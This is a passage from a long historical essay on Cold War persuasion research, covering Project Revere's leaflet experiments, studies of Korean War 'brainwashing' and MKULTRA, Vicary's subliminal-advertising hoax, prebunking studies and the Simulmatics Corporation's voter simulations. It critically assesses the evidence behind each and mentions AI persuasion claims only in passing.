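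Leaflets may still have helped. A hungry soldier who wants to surrender has to know how to do it without being shot, and a pass may give him the confidence to try. Bombing alone does not reliably make soldiers surrender either. Psywarrior's *Leaflets of Operation Desert Shield* quotes one writer who ranks a leaflet showing a B-52 among the most successful of the Gulf War, but points out that the Vietcong were terrified of the same aircraft and rarely surrendered because of it.

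Commanders could have learned more by withholding leaflets from a random selection of equally bombed units and comparing the surrenders. They would have lost some surrenders if the leaflets worked, and wind would have distorted part of the comparison by blowing some leaflets off target. Without such a test, the most visible evidence was the surrenders themselves. According to ARSOF History, which covers the US Army's special operations forces, pictures of thousands of Iraqis surrendering fuelled the campaign's reputation for success.

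### Postcards over Salt Lake City

Forty years earlier, the Air Force had recognised that it could learn little from such evidence. It had dropped more than two billion leaflets "with very little firm knowledge of their effect", as the sociologist Stuart Dodd later put it in a passage Friedman quotes in *Project Revere*. It wanted rules for how many leaflets to print, where and when to drop them, and how to write them. From 1951 to 1953 it paid Dodd's public opinion laboratory at the University of Washington about a third of a million dollars to find such rules.

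Lowery and De Fleur write that the Air Force let the researchers formulate the problem and asked only that they find out more about leaflets. Melvin De Fleur had a stake in this account because he worked on the project. Simpson regards the choice of medium as the catch, since leaflets mattered to the Air Force but had no substantial civilian use. The team dropped roughly three-quarters of a million leaflets on about 35 communities in five states.

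In July 1951 an Air Force plane scattered 55,000 yellow postcards over two residential areas of Salt Lake City, one at night and one by day. The card asked people what they would do if it were an enemy leaflet warning of an atomic attack that day. Children climbed trees and drainpipes to collect the cards, and one nine-year-old sold them for a penny each. Residents mailed back 3,940 cards, about 7 percent. Their answers included going to the cellar and praying a lot. The night and day drops did about equally well.

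The researchers asked newspapers and radio stations not to report on the drop until the interviews were finished. The method depended on this, because if the message appeared only on the leaflets, anyone who knew it had either read one or heard about it from someone who had. The researchers could then trace knowledge of the message to the leaflets much more confidently than an interrogator could trace a surrender to them.

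### Eight towns and diminishing returns

The main experiment, which De Fleur and his colleague Otto Larsen described in *The Flow of Information* (1958), tested how much difference it made to drop more leaflets. The team chose eight small towns in western Washington that were similar in size, climate and economy, and randomly assigned each a different number of leaflets per resident. At noon on a Wednesday, light planes spread the leaflets evenly over each town. In the text, the team explained that an enemy bomber could paralyse radios, telephones and newspapers, and that leaflets might then carry official instructions. They asked people to pass on spare copies and to mail back an attached postcard.

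Three days later interviewers called at every other household and asked what the leaflet had said. Two judges decided from the answers who knew the message. Lowery and De Fleur give the results, along with the predictions of a formula that the team fitted to them:

| Town | Leaflets per resident | Leaflets dropped | Knew the message | Formula's prediction | Mailed the postcard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
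| Orting | 1/4 | 325 | 25% | 25% | 3.5% |
| Sequim | 1/2 | 548 | 37% | 34% | 4.8% |
| Poulsbo | 1 | 1,306 | 30% | 43% | 5.9% |
| Oak Harbor | 2 | 2,950 | 44% | 52% | 9.2% |
| Ferndale | 4 | 4,060 | 63% | 61% | 14.8% |
| Arlington | 8 | 14,400 | 72% | 69% | 24.0% |
| Darrington | 16 | 16,832 | 82% | 78% | 21.8% |
| McCleary | 32 | 37,600 | 88% | 87% | 23.0% |

McCleary received 128 times as many leaflets per resident as Orting, but the share of its residents who learned the message was only three and a half times as large. The team borrowed its formula from nineteenth-century research on the senses, which had found that doubling the strength of a stimulus does not double the sensation. If *r* is the number of leaflets per resident and *p* is the percentage of residents who learn the message, then *p* = *a* log₂ *r* + *b*. Here *b*, the percentage expected at one leaflet per resident, is about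 43, and *a*, the gain from each doubling of *r*, is about 9 percentage points.

In a town of 1,000 people, going from one leaflet per person to two takes 1,000 extra leaflets and informs about 90 more people, or roughly 11 extra leaflets for each additional person informed. Going from 16 to 32 also informs about 90 more, but takes 16,000 extra leaflets, or about 180 for each additional person. Larsen recommended four to eight leaflets per person as the most efficient range.

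The general pattern of diminishing returns is convincing, but the exact formula is less certain. Poulsbo did worse than Sequim despite receiving twice as many leaflets per person. If the formula were correct, chance would produce a mismatch this large about 7 times in 100, so the data don't rule it out, but they don't strongly support it. Each ratio was also tested in only one town, so we can't separate the effect of the leaflets from the peculiarities of the town. The formula must also fail at high enough ratios, because at 128 leaflets per person it predicts that 105 percent of residents will know the message.

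The constants generalized poorly, as an earlier pilot in four similar towns shows. In the pilot, 18 percent of people knew the message at one leaflet per person, 32 percent at four and 55 percent at sixteen. The later experiment's figures were 30, 63 and 82 percent. The pilot used a different leaflet, and its figures apparently date from the end of the first day. But the project estimated that about 80 percent of the spread happened within a day, so timing explains only part of the difference. A planner who relied on the pilot's numbers would have badly misjudged Ferndale, a town in the same state.

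The postcards were a better test of whether people would act, and the returns differed from the formula's predictions by far more than chance would explain. Lowery and De Fleur attribute this to Arlington, where a volunteer civil defence group urged neighbours to send in their cards, but Sequim, Poulsbo and Oak Harbor returned clearly fewer than predicted. Everywhere, far fewer people mailed a card than knew the message. In McCleary, 88 percent of those interviewed knew the message, while 23 percent of the population mailed a card, even though it needed no stamp.

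The researchers also compared reasons for acting in one test by offering four matched communities different appeals, including earning a dollar, helping scientific research and being "a modern Paul Revere", after the rider who warned of British troops in 1775. The patriotic appeal brought in the most replies and involved the most people, but the dollar appeal had the highest rate of compliance. Both results concern small favours to what looked like a public service. Lowery and De Fleur say the project did not attempt propaganda in the usual sense, so it did not measure whether a leaflet could change people's loyalties.

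### Gold Shield Coffee

The Air Force also hoped that people would spread a message beyond those the leaflets reached. Early attempts failed because residents had little reason to repeat what they had read. The team then arranged with a coffee wholesaler to test a slogan, "Gold Shield Coffee; Good as Gold", in Issaquah, a town of about 1,000 people. Interviewers posing as the company's representatives taught it to 17 percent of households and gave each a pound of coffee. They promised another pound to every household that knew the slogan when they returned. A plane dropped 30,000 leaflets that advertised the offer without revealing the slogan.

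Coffee prices had just risen, and some residents ran out of the back door to tell a neighbour while the interviewer was still leaving by the front. In the end, 84 percent of those interviewed knew a recognisable version of the slogan. It stayed fairly accurate through the first two retellings, then lost words quickly. People dropped the brand name and kept "Good as Gold", or changed it to "better than gold", and one person gave a rival brand's slogan. Lowery and De Fleur concluded that anyone who wants a message to arrive intact should get it directly to each recipient.

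The eight towns gave a more realistic picture, since nobody there was rewarded with coffee for talking. In the four towns with the fewest leaflets per head, 63 percent of those who knew the message had got it through another person, compared with 48 percent in the other four. In 338 of the 424 transfers that De Fleur and Larsen classified by the relationship between giver and receiver, one person handed another a leaflet. In only 86 did they tell the other person about it. Children were especially active and often brought leaflets home to their parents.

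These results contradict a non-technical report that the project prepared for the Air Force. According to Friedman's summary, the report said that more people would hear about a leaflet in conversation than would see one. In Larsen's own digest of the eight-town experiment, the share who heard the message orally was about 6 percent.

### Dodd's formulas and untested audiences

In *Formulas for Spreading Opinions* (1958), Dodd described the contract as a "coveted opportunity" to begin testing a general formula that would predict any social action as the product of a few measurable factors. A simple version for leaflets might multiply the share of people who find one (say 50 percent), the share of finders who read it (80 percent) and the share of readers who do as it asks (25 percent), predicting that 10 percent of people would comply. The arithmetic would be the same in any country, but researchers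 would need to measure each factor again, because a North Korean soldier who could be punished for holding a leaflet would not behave like a householder in Orting.

Nobody on the project took those measurements. The researchers had planned to repeat their work in Japan, Korea, North Africa and Spain, but the plans lapsed when the Air Force reorganised its psychological warfare research. The historian Ron Robin, whom Friedman quotes, describes Revere's rules as "purged of cultural qualifications". But the project's report said only that many of the findings might apply to foreign, hostile cultures, and that a fuller evaluation would need data from other projects. Larsen wrote in 1954 that the limits of generalising from the eight towns "are not known".

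The American audience was also unusually willing, partly because of what the researchers told it. In Salt Lake City the postcard was addressed to "Civil Defense", and in the pilot towns the leaflets carried the signature of the state's civil defence director. The researchers were more open in the main experiment, where the leaflet told readers they were part of a scientific test and the postcard named Project Revere and the university. One version mentioned "weapons research". McCleary Washington Glimpses' *When 35,000 leaflets fell on McCleary* recounts that town officials knew in advance but residents did not.

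None of the leaflet texts that Friedman reproduces names the Air Force as the sponsor. Simpson reports that the Air Force's sponsorship was considered classified at the time and that Dodd left it out of an early article in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. The secrecy was incomplete, since *Newsweek* had reported within weeks that an Air Force plane made the Salt Lake City drop, and Dodd openly named his sponsor in 1958. Simpson also accuses the project of spreading fear of Soviet bombers during the "bomber gap" scare. The leaflets did play on that fear, but the scare came in the mid-1950s, after the drops had ended.

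### What civilian researchers kept

The project produced 54 journal papers and several doctoral dissertations, so its work reached many scholars with no connection to the Air Force. Its clearest successors were studies of how news travels. From the mid-1950s, journalism and communication researchers traced how quickly people learned of events such as Senator Robert Taft's death, and later the Kennedy assassination, and whether they heard from the media or from one another. Revere's researchers had already charted the spread of a message hour by hour, and their work on distortion gave these later researchers a reason to ask what people had heard as well as when.

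The connection with marketing is weaker. Revere borrowed free samples and a slogan from the coffee trade. Advertisers also had the same question about repeated advertisements that Revere had about repeated leaflets, and earlier studies of advertising had given contradictory answers. Lowery and De Fleur suggest that the formula could be tested on any medium in which researchers can measure the dose and the response, but they report no advertiser who used it.

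## "Brainwashing" and CIA research on controlling belief

While Dodd's team counted postcards in Washington State, the CIA was paying for research on a more frightening idea, that Communist governments had learned to take over a person's mind. The journalist Edward Hunter made the word "brainwashing" famous. In September 1950 a Miami newspaper published his article "Brain-washing Tactics Force Chinese Into Ranks of Communist Party". Smithsonian magazine's *The True Story of Brainwashing and How It Shaped America* reports that Hunter described a hypnotic process that turned people into mindless automatons, and translated its name from the Mandarin words for "wash" and "brain". History News Network's *Remembering Brainwashing* adds that he had worked during the Second World War for the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's forerunner.

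Confessions at the Moscow trials of the 1930s, and later in Eastern Europe, also worried American officials. Strong-willed defendants such as the Hungarian cardinal József Mindszenty had confessed to crimes that Western observers thought were plainly invented. Bryn Mawr College's *Intelligence & Warfare* traces the CIA's interest to these confessions. The agency began experimenting before it knew how the police had obtained them. In October 1950, according to a 1979 book by the journalist John Marks, it chose 25 North Korean prisoners of war as the first subjects of Project Bluebird, the forerunner of MKULTRA. The Intercept (2026) reports that newly declassified CIA documents confirm for the first time that such tests on Korean prisoners took place. The tests began before China had captured most of the Americans whose behaviour later seemed to prove the threat, and more than five years before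 the CIA had a finished study of Communist interrogators' methods.

### What happened to the American prisoners

The website Korean War Educator lists 7,140 Americans as captured and interned in the Korean War. Of these, 4,418 came home, 21 refused repatriation, and the remaining 2,701 (38 percent) died. In the camps, many prisoners had signed peace petitions or made broadcasts for their captors, and some airmen had confessed to waging germ warfare. Many Americans took this as evidence of brainwashing. According to *Brainwashing in Korea*, a news report from November 1957, Colonel John Booth, an Air Force surgeon, told a civic club that about 70 percent of the captured soldiers had become traitors.

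Researchers who had questioned the returning men disagreed. The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed many of them in 1953. In *Brainwashing* (1960), he reported that estimates of how many prisoners had collaborated at least once ranged from 10 to 70 percent, depending on what counted as collaboration. Booth's figure is the top of that range and is hard to reach without including small acts. Global Dashboard quotes Schein's view that most men collaborated by doing things that seemed trivial to them. Schein put the amount of ideological conversion at "virtually none".

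Much of the argument about brainwashing confused compliance (doing what someone demands) with conversion (coming to believe in it). Suppose the owner of the only factory in the flood-barrier town tells his 200 workers to sign a petition for the tax or lose their jobs, and 190 sign. If 80 workers then vote yes in a secret ballot, and the same 80 would have voted yes without the threat, compliance is 95 percent and the persuasion effect is zero.

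Even compliance was hard to count among the prisoners. Biderman's *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War* (1957) drew on interviews with the 235 airmen whom China returned. He arranged their responses to demands for a confession on a scale from refusing to talk at all to complete identification with the captor. Some men in between wrote a confession but would not sign it, and others filled one with obvious contradictions. Nobody reached complete identification. Men under persistent pressure had all mixed resistance with compliance, so Biderman thought one could truthfully say either that all of them had resisted or that all had complied.

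The fullest study came from two physicians at Cornell's medical school, Lawrence Hinkle and Harold Wolff, who observed released prisoners for weeks and followed some for months. Their report, *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination of "Enemies of the State"* (1956), counted 78 airmen whom interrogators had pressed for germ-warfare confessions, of whom 38 confessed. Biderman thought that interrogators had made some attempt of this kind on about half of the 235 airmen, so the confession rate could be about a half or about a third, depending on how much pressure counts as an attempt. Air Force researchers found no link between resistance and a man's rank, education, religion or length of service.

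Hinkle and Wolff also found no secret technique. The interrogators used police practices that could have been developed without scientists, and many were older than the Russian Revolution. Biderman likewise found "nothing new or spectacular" in what he had studied. His audiences often found this hard to believe and asked whether he had missed something.

Hinkle and Wolff found that few of the 21 men who stayed behind had any real interest in Communism, even though these men look like the best evidence of conversion because they gave up so much to stay. Their fellow prisoners regarded most of the 21 as informers, so they had good reason to expect charges at home, and the Chinese promised them education and a better living. Some were disappointed and later returned to the United States.

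The harder cases were civilians. China arrested several hundred Western missionaries, business people and others after the revolution and held some of them for up to four years. A few walked into Hong Kong praising their captors, and the press called them brainwashed. Hinkle and Wolff found that these few had spoken fluent Chinese before their arrest, had chosen to stay after the revolution, and mostly had long-standing sympathies with socialism. After several months of freedom, most of them drifted back to roughly their old views. They were also not typical, since the great majority of released prisoners said little or nothing in public.

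Some changes lasted. Schein estimated that perhaps 50 Westerners had gone through the full indoctrination programme, and several of them still believed they were guilty after they came home. Hinkle and Wolff also acknowledged that a small proportion of converts changed for a long time or permanently. So captors sometimes converted people, but this took years of control over a prisoner's whole life and worked mainly on people already inclined to agree.

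These studies measured belief much less reliably than the Army's film experiments had. Nobody had recorded the prisoners' opinions before their capture, and there was no control group. Returning soldiers also had a strong motive to deny any sympathy for Communism to military interviewers, since they might face charges. The three studies were not fully independent either, because Hinkle and Wolff drew on Army and Air Force investigations. The researchers could therefore have missed modest shifts in opinion, though hardly an irresistible technique, since 40 of the 78 airmen had resisted and more than 99 percent of the surviving prisoners had gone home.

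Bunk's *Brainwashing Has a Grim History That We Shouldn't Dismiss* argues that "coercive persuasion" remains a real threat. The prisoner studies support the claim about coercion, since captors obtained confessions from men who knew them to be false. Specialists continued to disagree about how far prisoners accepted their captors' views, and the CIA's *Review Coercive Persuasion*, a review of Schein's later book on the subject, describes the question as still under debate. But current claims of superhuman AI persuasion are about changing a free person's convictions with a message alone, which nobody in these studies had done.

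### MKULTRA

The CIA had commissioned Hinkle and Wolff's work and received their report in April 1956. The published version disclosed only that they had been consultants to the Defense Department. If the enemy had no secret brainwashing technique, the agency had lost its main reason to look for one of its own. Yet MKULTRA, which it had started in 1953 to study drugs and the control of behaviour, continued until 1964.

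Most of what the public knows about the scale of MKULTRA comes from an August 1977 Senate hearing, published as the Select Committee on Intelligence's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977). CIA director Stansfield Turner told senators that the programme had 149 subprojects and involved 185 outside researchers and assistants at 80 institutions, including 44 colleges and universities, 12 hospitals and 3 prisons. Most of these people and institutions did not know that the CIA was funding the work. The CIA sent some of the money through a front called the Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology, which also funded ordinary social science, such as a study of refugees from the Hungarian uprising of 1956.

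In at least six subprojects, researchers tested drugs on people who did not know it, and Turner could not rule this out for some of 19 others. In 1953 Frank Olson, a civilian employee of the Army, fell to his death from a hotel window about a week after the CIA had given him LSD without his knowledge. Other subjects were ill for hours or days. The agency did not follow up effectively with the subjects, and in 1977 it still could not identify most of them.

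Senator Edward Kennedy told the hearing that the CIA acknowledged that these tests "made little scientific sense". The agents who watched the subjects were not trained scientific observers and could seldom reach them after the first few hours. The tests also lacked the control groups and later questionnaires that the Army had used in its film tests. An agent who watched one drugged stranger for an evening could not separate the drug's effect from the effects of alcohol, fear or the man's ordinary character, and he could learn nothing about lasting belief.

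The surviving files are too incomplete to show that every subproject failed. In January 1973 Richard Helms, then the CIA's director, had the records destroyed. Seven boxes survived because a budget office had stored them separately, but they hold mostly vouchers and approvals, with few progress reports. The judgement that MKULTRA found no way to control belief therefore rests on the poor design of its tests and the testimony of people who had worked on it. One of them, the psychologist John Gittinger, said that by 1961 or 1962 he was satisfied that brainwashing by drugs or other exotic means did not exist. He complained that *The Manchurian Candidate*, a film about a brainwashed American soldier, had "made something impossible look plausible".

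Secrecy helps to explain why the agency took so long to stop. Outside scientists could not criticise experiments they had never heard of, and researchers who did not know their sponsor could not object to its purposes. Even inside the CIA, nobody could later compare a subproject's aims with its results, because the practice, as the inspector general noted in 1963, was to keep no records of how officials planned and approved tests. An inspection in 1957 had described much of the same work, but the programme continued until the 1963 report led to its closure.

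Hinkle and Wolff had published the correct account of brainwashing in a medical journal, and Schein and Biderman had published theirs too. But the public did not learn that the CIA's own specialists agreed. In *Conditioned Reflex, Drugs and Hypnosis in Communist Interrogations*, a secret CIA article from the late 1950s, Hilden reported that no scientists had helped to develop the Communist methods. He found no case in which interrogators had relied on drugs or hypnosis to get a confession, and wrote that Soviet police officers had "an earthy contempt for psychology". Another CIA paper, *Brainwashing from a Psychological Viewpoint*, criticised the "uncritical use" of the word and the anxiety it caused. Hilden's article stayed classified until 1994, but officers such as Booth were free to tell civic clubs the opposite of what it reported.

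### Popcorn and Coca-Cola

An editor's note above Hilden's article said that the article and the one after it would debunk exotic methods, including some "ballyhooed for commercial use". The commercial method was subliminal advertising, which means showing a message too briefly or faintly for anyone to notice it. Gafford's *The Operational Potential of Subliminal Perception*, another secret CIA article, examined whether an intelligence service could use the method. Psychologists had studied subliminal perception for at least 70 years, but the market researcher James Vicary had just made it famous.

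On 12 September 1957 Vicary held a press conference about an experiment at a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey. According to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, he said that for six weeks that summer he had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on the screen every five seconds during *Picnic*. He claimed popcorn sales had risen by about 58 percent and Coca-Cola sales by about 18 percent.

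Even if Vicary had run the test as he said, these figures would prove little without a control group, since hot weather or a film called *Picnic* could also have raised sales. Accounts also disagree on how long each message lasted. Scientific American gives 3/1,000 of a second, while Discover's *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?* gives 1/3,000.

Scientists who tried to repeat Vicary's result found no effect on behaviour, according to Business Insider. The cinema's manager had never heard of him, and the building was too small for the audience he claimed. In 1962 Vicary gave an interview to the trade magazine *Advertising Age*. Business Insider writes that he admitted to a hoax, while Discover quotes a narrower admission, that he had collected too little data "to be meaningful". By either account, he had no basis for his sales figures. Later experiments have found that subliminal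 messages can influence behaviour in certain circumstances, but they are not evidence for his claim.

Vicary had far fewer resources than the CIA, but for five years his story was nearly as successful. Many Americans already feared hidden mind control, and he gave exact percentages without releasing his data. But other people could check his story because he had named a town and a cinema, whereas nobody could check an MKULTRA test that way.

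### From inoculation to prebunking

Other psychologists asked how to protect people from persuasion. Arthur Lumsdaine, one of Hovland's wartime colleagues, and Irving Janis published an early experiment in 1953. They played American high-school students a talk arguing that the Soviet Union could not produce large numbers of atomic bombs for at least five years. Some students heard only the arguments for this view, while others heard a two-sided version of the kind Hovland's section had tested on soldiers. The two versions worked about equally well at first. A week later, some students heard a second talk arguing the opposite. Among these students, the effect of the one-sided version almost disappeared, but most of the effect of the two-sided version remained.

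William McGuire developed this result into a theory from 1961. He chose beliefs that hardly anyone disputes, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal, because people who have never heard a belief attacked have had no practice in defending it. Some participants read arguments for the belief, and others read weak arguments against it, each followed by a refutation. Everyone later read a strong attack. The supporting arguments gave little protection, while people who had seen the weak attacks refuted kept much more of their original belief. McGuire compared this to a vaccine, which exposes the body to a weakened germ so it can build a defence. He made the link to Korea himself in the title of a 1970 magazine article, "A Vaccine for Brainwash". Undisputed beliefs suited the theory unusually well, however, because most residents have already heard attacks on their opinion about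 a contested subject such as the flood-barrier tax.

The idea is now called "prebunking", because the warning comes before the falsehood. The University of Bristol's *Experiment on YouTube shows potential to 'inoculate' millions of users against misinformation* describes it as giving people a "micro-dose" of misinformation in advance. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) worked with Jigsaw, a unit of Google, to test five short videos in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*. The videos teach viewers to recognise manipulative techniques and don't try to refute particular claims. One uses a line from *Star Wars* to explain the false dichotomy, in which a speaker pretends there are only two choices. Using fiction also avoids telling people what to think about a live political question, which can make them hold their existing views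 more firmly.

The team preregistered seven studies. In six randomised experiments with 6,464 people, those who watched the videos became better at recognising the techniques, telling trustworthy content from untrustworthy content, and deciding what to share. In the seventh study, the team ran the videos as advertisements on YouTube, with 22,632 users, to avoid assigning people to watch them. In an article for Social Science Space (2022), the researchers reported that viewers there were 5–10% better than a control group at identifying misinformation, at a cost of less than 4p per view. If the lower figure means 5 percentage points, 1,000 views would cost up to £40 and produce about 50 extra correct answers, or up to 80p for each. If it means 5 percent of the control group's score, and half of the control group answered correctly, the gain would be 2.5 points and the cost of each extra correct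 answer would double.

This effect is small but more believable than Vicary's, because the study had a control group and took place where people could ignore the message. Google, which owns YouTube and sells its advertising space, planned a campaign with similar videos in Poland and the Czech Republic for September 2022, to counter disinformation about refugees from the war in Ukraine. The YouTube result concerns recognition, though, and viewers who can spot a false dichotomy may still believe one that favours their own side. The US Army's films had also taught soldiers a great deal without changing what they were willing to do.

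## The Simulmatics Corporation's simulated voters

Hovland, Dodd and McGuire all needed real people to test messages on. The Simulmatics Corporation, which opened in New York in February 1959, proposed to test them on a computer model of the public. Its founder, Edward Greenfield, was an advertising man and political consultant who wanted to help the Democrats win back the White House. According to Slashdot's *Long Before Cambridge Analytica, Simulmatics Linked Data and Politics*, he told investors that the firm would mainly be "estimating probable human behavior by the use of computer technology".

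Greenfield recruited social scientists to build the model. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), chaired the research board, and Robert Abelson came from Hovland's department at Yale. The firm first used its methods for a political party, then for companies and only later for the Pentagon. But many of its scientists had trained in psychological warfare research, so for them the Pentagon work was partly a return to military research.

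### 480 types of voter

The firm started with about 100,000 interviews from old Gallup and Roper polls. The New Republic's *The Anti-Democratic Origins of Voter Prediction*, a review of Jill Lepore's history of the firm, explains that the researchers sorted the respondents into 480 types, such as "Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower income, female". They also sorted the poll questions into 52 groups of issues. For each type and issue, the computer could look up how many people had been for, against or undecided. To represent a state, the researchers combined the types in proportion to their numbers there. This assumes that people of the same type hold the same opinions wherever they live, for example that lower-income Protestant women in rural Iowa agree with those in rural Ohio.

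The 100,000 interviews provided limited data on each voter type. Spread evenly over the 480 types, they come to about 208 people per type, and fewer on any one issue because pollsters do not ask every question in every poll. With 208 people, chance alone can easily make a type's measured support for something 7 percentage points too high or too low.

Greenfield and Pool promised much finer predictions than that. In a proposal quoted in Bunk's *How the Simulmatics Corporation Invented the Future*, an extract from Lepore's work, they imagined Kennedy's party considering a strong civil rights speech in the Deep South. The model might predict that the speech would lose 2 to 3 percent of the vote in several Southern states that the Democrats would carry anyway, and gain half a percent in a crucial Northern one. Combining many voter types reduces the sampling error in a state's total. But the old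 polls included no experiment with such a speech, so the researchers had to assume how people would respond.

### Simulating the religious issue

The firm's best-known simulation modelled what would happen if Kennedy's Catholicism dominated the 1960 election. In *The Simulmatics Project* (1961), Pool and Abelson based the simulation's rules on "cross-pressure", an idea from earlier voting research. A Catholic Democrat had no reason to change, because party and religion both favoured Kennedy. A Protestant Democrat or a Catholic Republican might feel pulled in two directions, and could switch sides or stay at home.

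The table applies simplified rules of this kind to two invented states with 1,000 voters each. It leaves out independents, other religions and people who don't vote. Suppose 15 percent of Protestant Democrats have told pollsters they would not vote for a Catholic, and a third of Catholic Republicans would switch to Kennedy.

| Group | Rule | Voters in state A | Change for Kennedy in A | Voters in state B | Change for Kennedy in B |
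|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protestant Democrats | 15% leave | 260 | −39 | 440 | −66 |
| Catholic Democrats | All stay | 240 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Protestant Republicans | All stay | 350 | 0 | 440 | 0 |
| Catholic Republicans | One-third switch | 150 | +50 | 60 | +20 |

The Democrats begin with 500 votes in each state. Kennedy ends with 511 in state A, where 39 percent of voters are Catholic, and 454 in state B, where 12 percent are. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, and the result depends almost entirely on the two assumed percentages.

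In August 1960 the firm advised Kennedy to confront the issue of his Catholicism. It reasoned that he had already lost most of the votes he would lose over his religion, and that arguing openly about prejudice could win him others. The Saturday Evening Post's *The People Machine* (2018) quotes the firm's conclusion that "it makes no sense to brush the religious issue under the rug". According to The New Republic, the firm expected black and Jewish voters to respond well if Kennedy condemned anti-Catholic prejudice.

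This advice went further than rules like those in the table, which describe how people react to having a Catholic on the ballot, but not how they react to what he says. The analysts were relying on their own judgement when they claimed that a speech against prejudice would win votes. They may have been right, but they had not tested the claim on a computer.

### What a correlation of 0.8 shows

After the election, Pool and Abelson compared the simulated results with the real ones in each state outside the South and reported a correlation of about 0.8. The simulation therefore accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variation among those states (0.8 squared is 0.64), a respectable result for a model built on polls that predated the campaign.

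The simplest rival forecast, that each state would vote as it did last time, would have done much worse than the model. Across the 35 states outside the South (counting Kentucky and Oklahoma as Southern), the official returns give a correlation of only about 0.45 between Adlai Stevenson's share of the vote in 1956 and Kennedy's in 1960. Past votes alone would therefore have accounted for about a fifth of the variation.

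Pool and Abelson's model mostly added the effect of religion to past voting patterns. Between 1956 and 1960, the Democratic share rose from 42 to 64 percent in Rhode Island and from 40 to 60 percent in Massachusetts, both heavily Catholic. It stayed at 42 percent in South Dakota, which had far fewer Catholics. A forecaster could probably have reproduced much of this pattern without 480 voter types, by taking each state's 1956 result and adding points according to its Catholic population. The model needed to beat that forecast to show that its extra detail was useful.

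Correlation also ignores some large errors. A forecast that is 10 points too high in every state has the same correlation with the results as one that is exactly right. It can also fail to distinguish between different accounts of who changed their minds. Suppose one model assumes that Catholics move 20 points towards Kennedy and Protestants 5 points away, while another assumes 13 points and 2 points. If the states all start from the same vote, the models predict these changes:

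| Catholic share of the state | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.5 points | −0.5 points |
| 30% | +2.5 points | +2.5 points |
| 50% | +7.5 points | +5.5 points |

Both sets of predictions rise in a straight line with the Catholic share, so they would correlate equally with any actual results. But Kennedy would want to know which was right before raising the subject, because the first model predicts he would lose more than twice as many Protestants as the second does.

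Even a model with the right number for every group might not show what effect persuasion had. Catholics could have moved to Kennedy because he was Catholic, whatever he said about it. Kennedy spoke openly about his religion, and nobody could compare the result with an election in which he kept quiet. To test the firm's advice, the campaign could have broadcast a speech on religion in a random selection of towns. If the model had correctly predicted the effects of several such speeches, there would have been some reason to trust it as a substitute for an audience. The same standard applies to the simulated people whom AIs try to persuade in today's tests.

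### The robot strategist

The public first heard about the project from an article by Thomas Morgan in *Harper's*, published shortly before Kennedy took office. According to a critical review of Lepore's book in Business Standard, newspapers across the country took up the story of a "robot campaign strategist", and the scandal briefly threatened Kennedy's legitimacy. Few readers could have known that Morgan was a friend of Greenfield's and had edited the reports he was describing. Within months he had a share in the company and was running its publicity. Greenfield thought all publicity was good, and the firm soon had new corporate clients.

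Evidence that the reports changed Kennedy's campaign is much weaker. Kennedy did speak out against religious prejudice, most famously to Protestant ministers in Houston in September 1960, and he went on to win among black and Jewish voters. But he had already confronted the issue in the West Virginia primary that spring, months before the firm gave its advice. He also had his own full-time pollster, Louis Harris. Lepore, quoted in The New Republic, found that many of the firm's recommendations matched "fairly commonplace political wisdom" among his advisers.

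According to GPB's *If Then*, the campaign called the firm "ineffective and duplicitous". Kennedy's aides had a motive to say so, since they did not want voters to think a computer had elected him, but the timing supports their account. The firm's reports may have strengthened a decision Kennedy had already made, but there is no good evidence that they caused it.

Some critics made the firm sound more powerful than it was. Eugene Burdick, a political scientist who had worked with Greenfield, published *The 480*, a thriller about the firm, in 1964. He warned of a "new underworld" of well-meaning people with computers who might rebuild American politics. A warning like this is also good advertising because it assumes the product works.

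### From advertisers to Saigon

The firm's later clients included the advertising agency Young & Rubicam. Simulmatics offered advertisers a simulation called Media-Mix, which estimated who would see a given schedule of advertisements. Estimating who would see an advertisement was easier than predicting whether it would persuade them. In Project Revere, too, spreading a message had been easier than getting people to act on it.

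The firm's work went badly when it had a public deadline. *The New York Times* hired the firm to help cover the 1962 elections, and Library Journal's *If Then* quotes a description of the results as a "disorganized shambles". Lyndon Johnson turned the firm down for his 1964 campaign, but *Candidates, issues and strategies* (Pool, Abelson and Popkin, 1965) extended the simulation to that election anyway. By then, the firm was turning to the Defense Department, where Pool had excellent connections.

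Simulmatics did its main Vietnam work under contract to the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). The Pentagon wanted to know whether its attempts to win over the Vietnamese population were succeeding. The firm opened an office in Saigon, surveyed civilians, soldiers and former Viet Cong fighters, and used their answers to draw up psychological profiles. It had no special talent for this kind of ordinary interviewing. The New Republic reports that none of its American staff in Saigon seemed willing or able to learn Vietnamese. They relied on local interpreters but told them almost nothing about the purpose of the research, so interviews often went off course. Some managers spent more time building lavish facilities than doing research.

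Vietnam was the firm's most profitable venture, but it produced little usable research. In 1967, after what Lepore describes as "allegations of negligence, malfeasance, and even fraud", the Defense Department closed the project and sent the team home. The firm kept some military work, and in May 1968 it submitted *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968), prepared for an Army research team. The study examined the American scheme for grading how far the government controlled each hamlet.

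The firm's own failings explain only part of this record. *The Best-Laid Schemes* (Deitchman, 1976) covers the Pentagon's social research in these years without singling out Simulmatics. Deitchman was an insider who had promoted this research, which gives his criticism more weight than an outsider's. He reports that people who reflected on the work in Vietnam came to think that its methods were generally inadequate and that its results might be misleading. Officials assumed that suitable methods already existed, and researchers assumed that the ones they knew would work, so every study also became a test of its methods. Approval could take a year or more, by which time the commander who had asked the question might have left.

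His account also shows how the sponsor chose what was studied. Many social scientists in Vietnam suspected that bombing and shelling villages weakened loyalty to the government more than it weakened the Viet Cong's fighting strength. Their only evidence was scattered conversations, so Pool proposed a large interview study of how military operations affected villagers and the enemy. Deitchman thought the study might be impossible to carry out but was important enough to pilot. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, said the subject was not for study.

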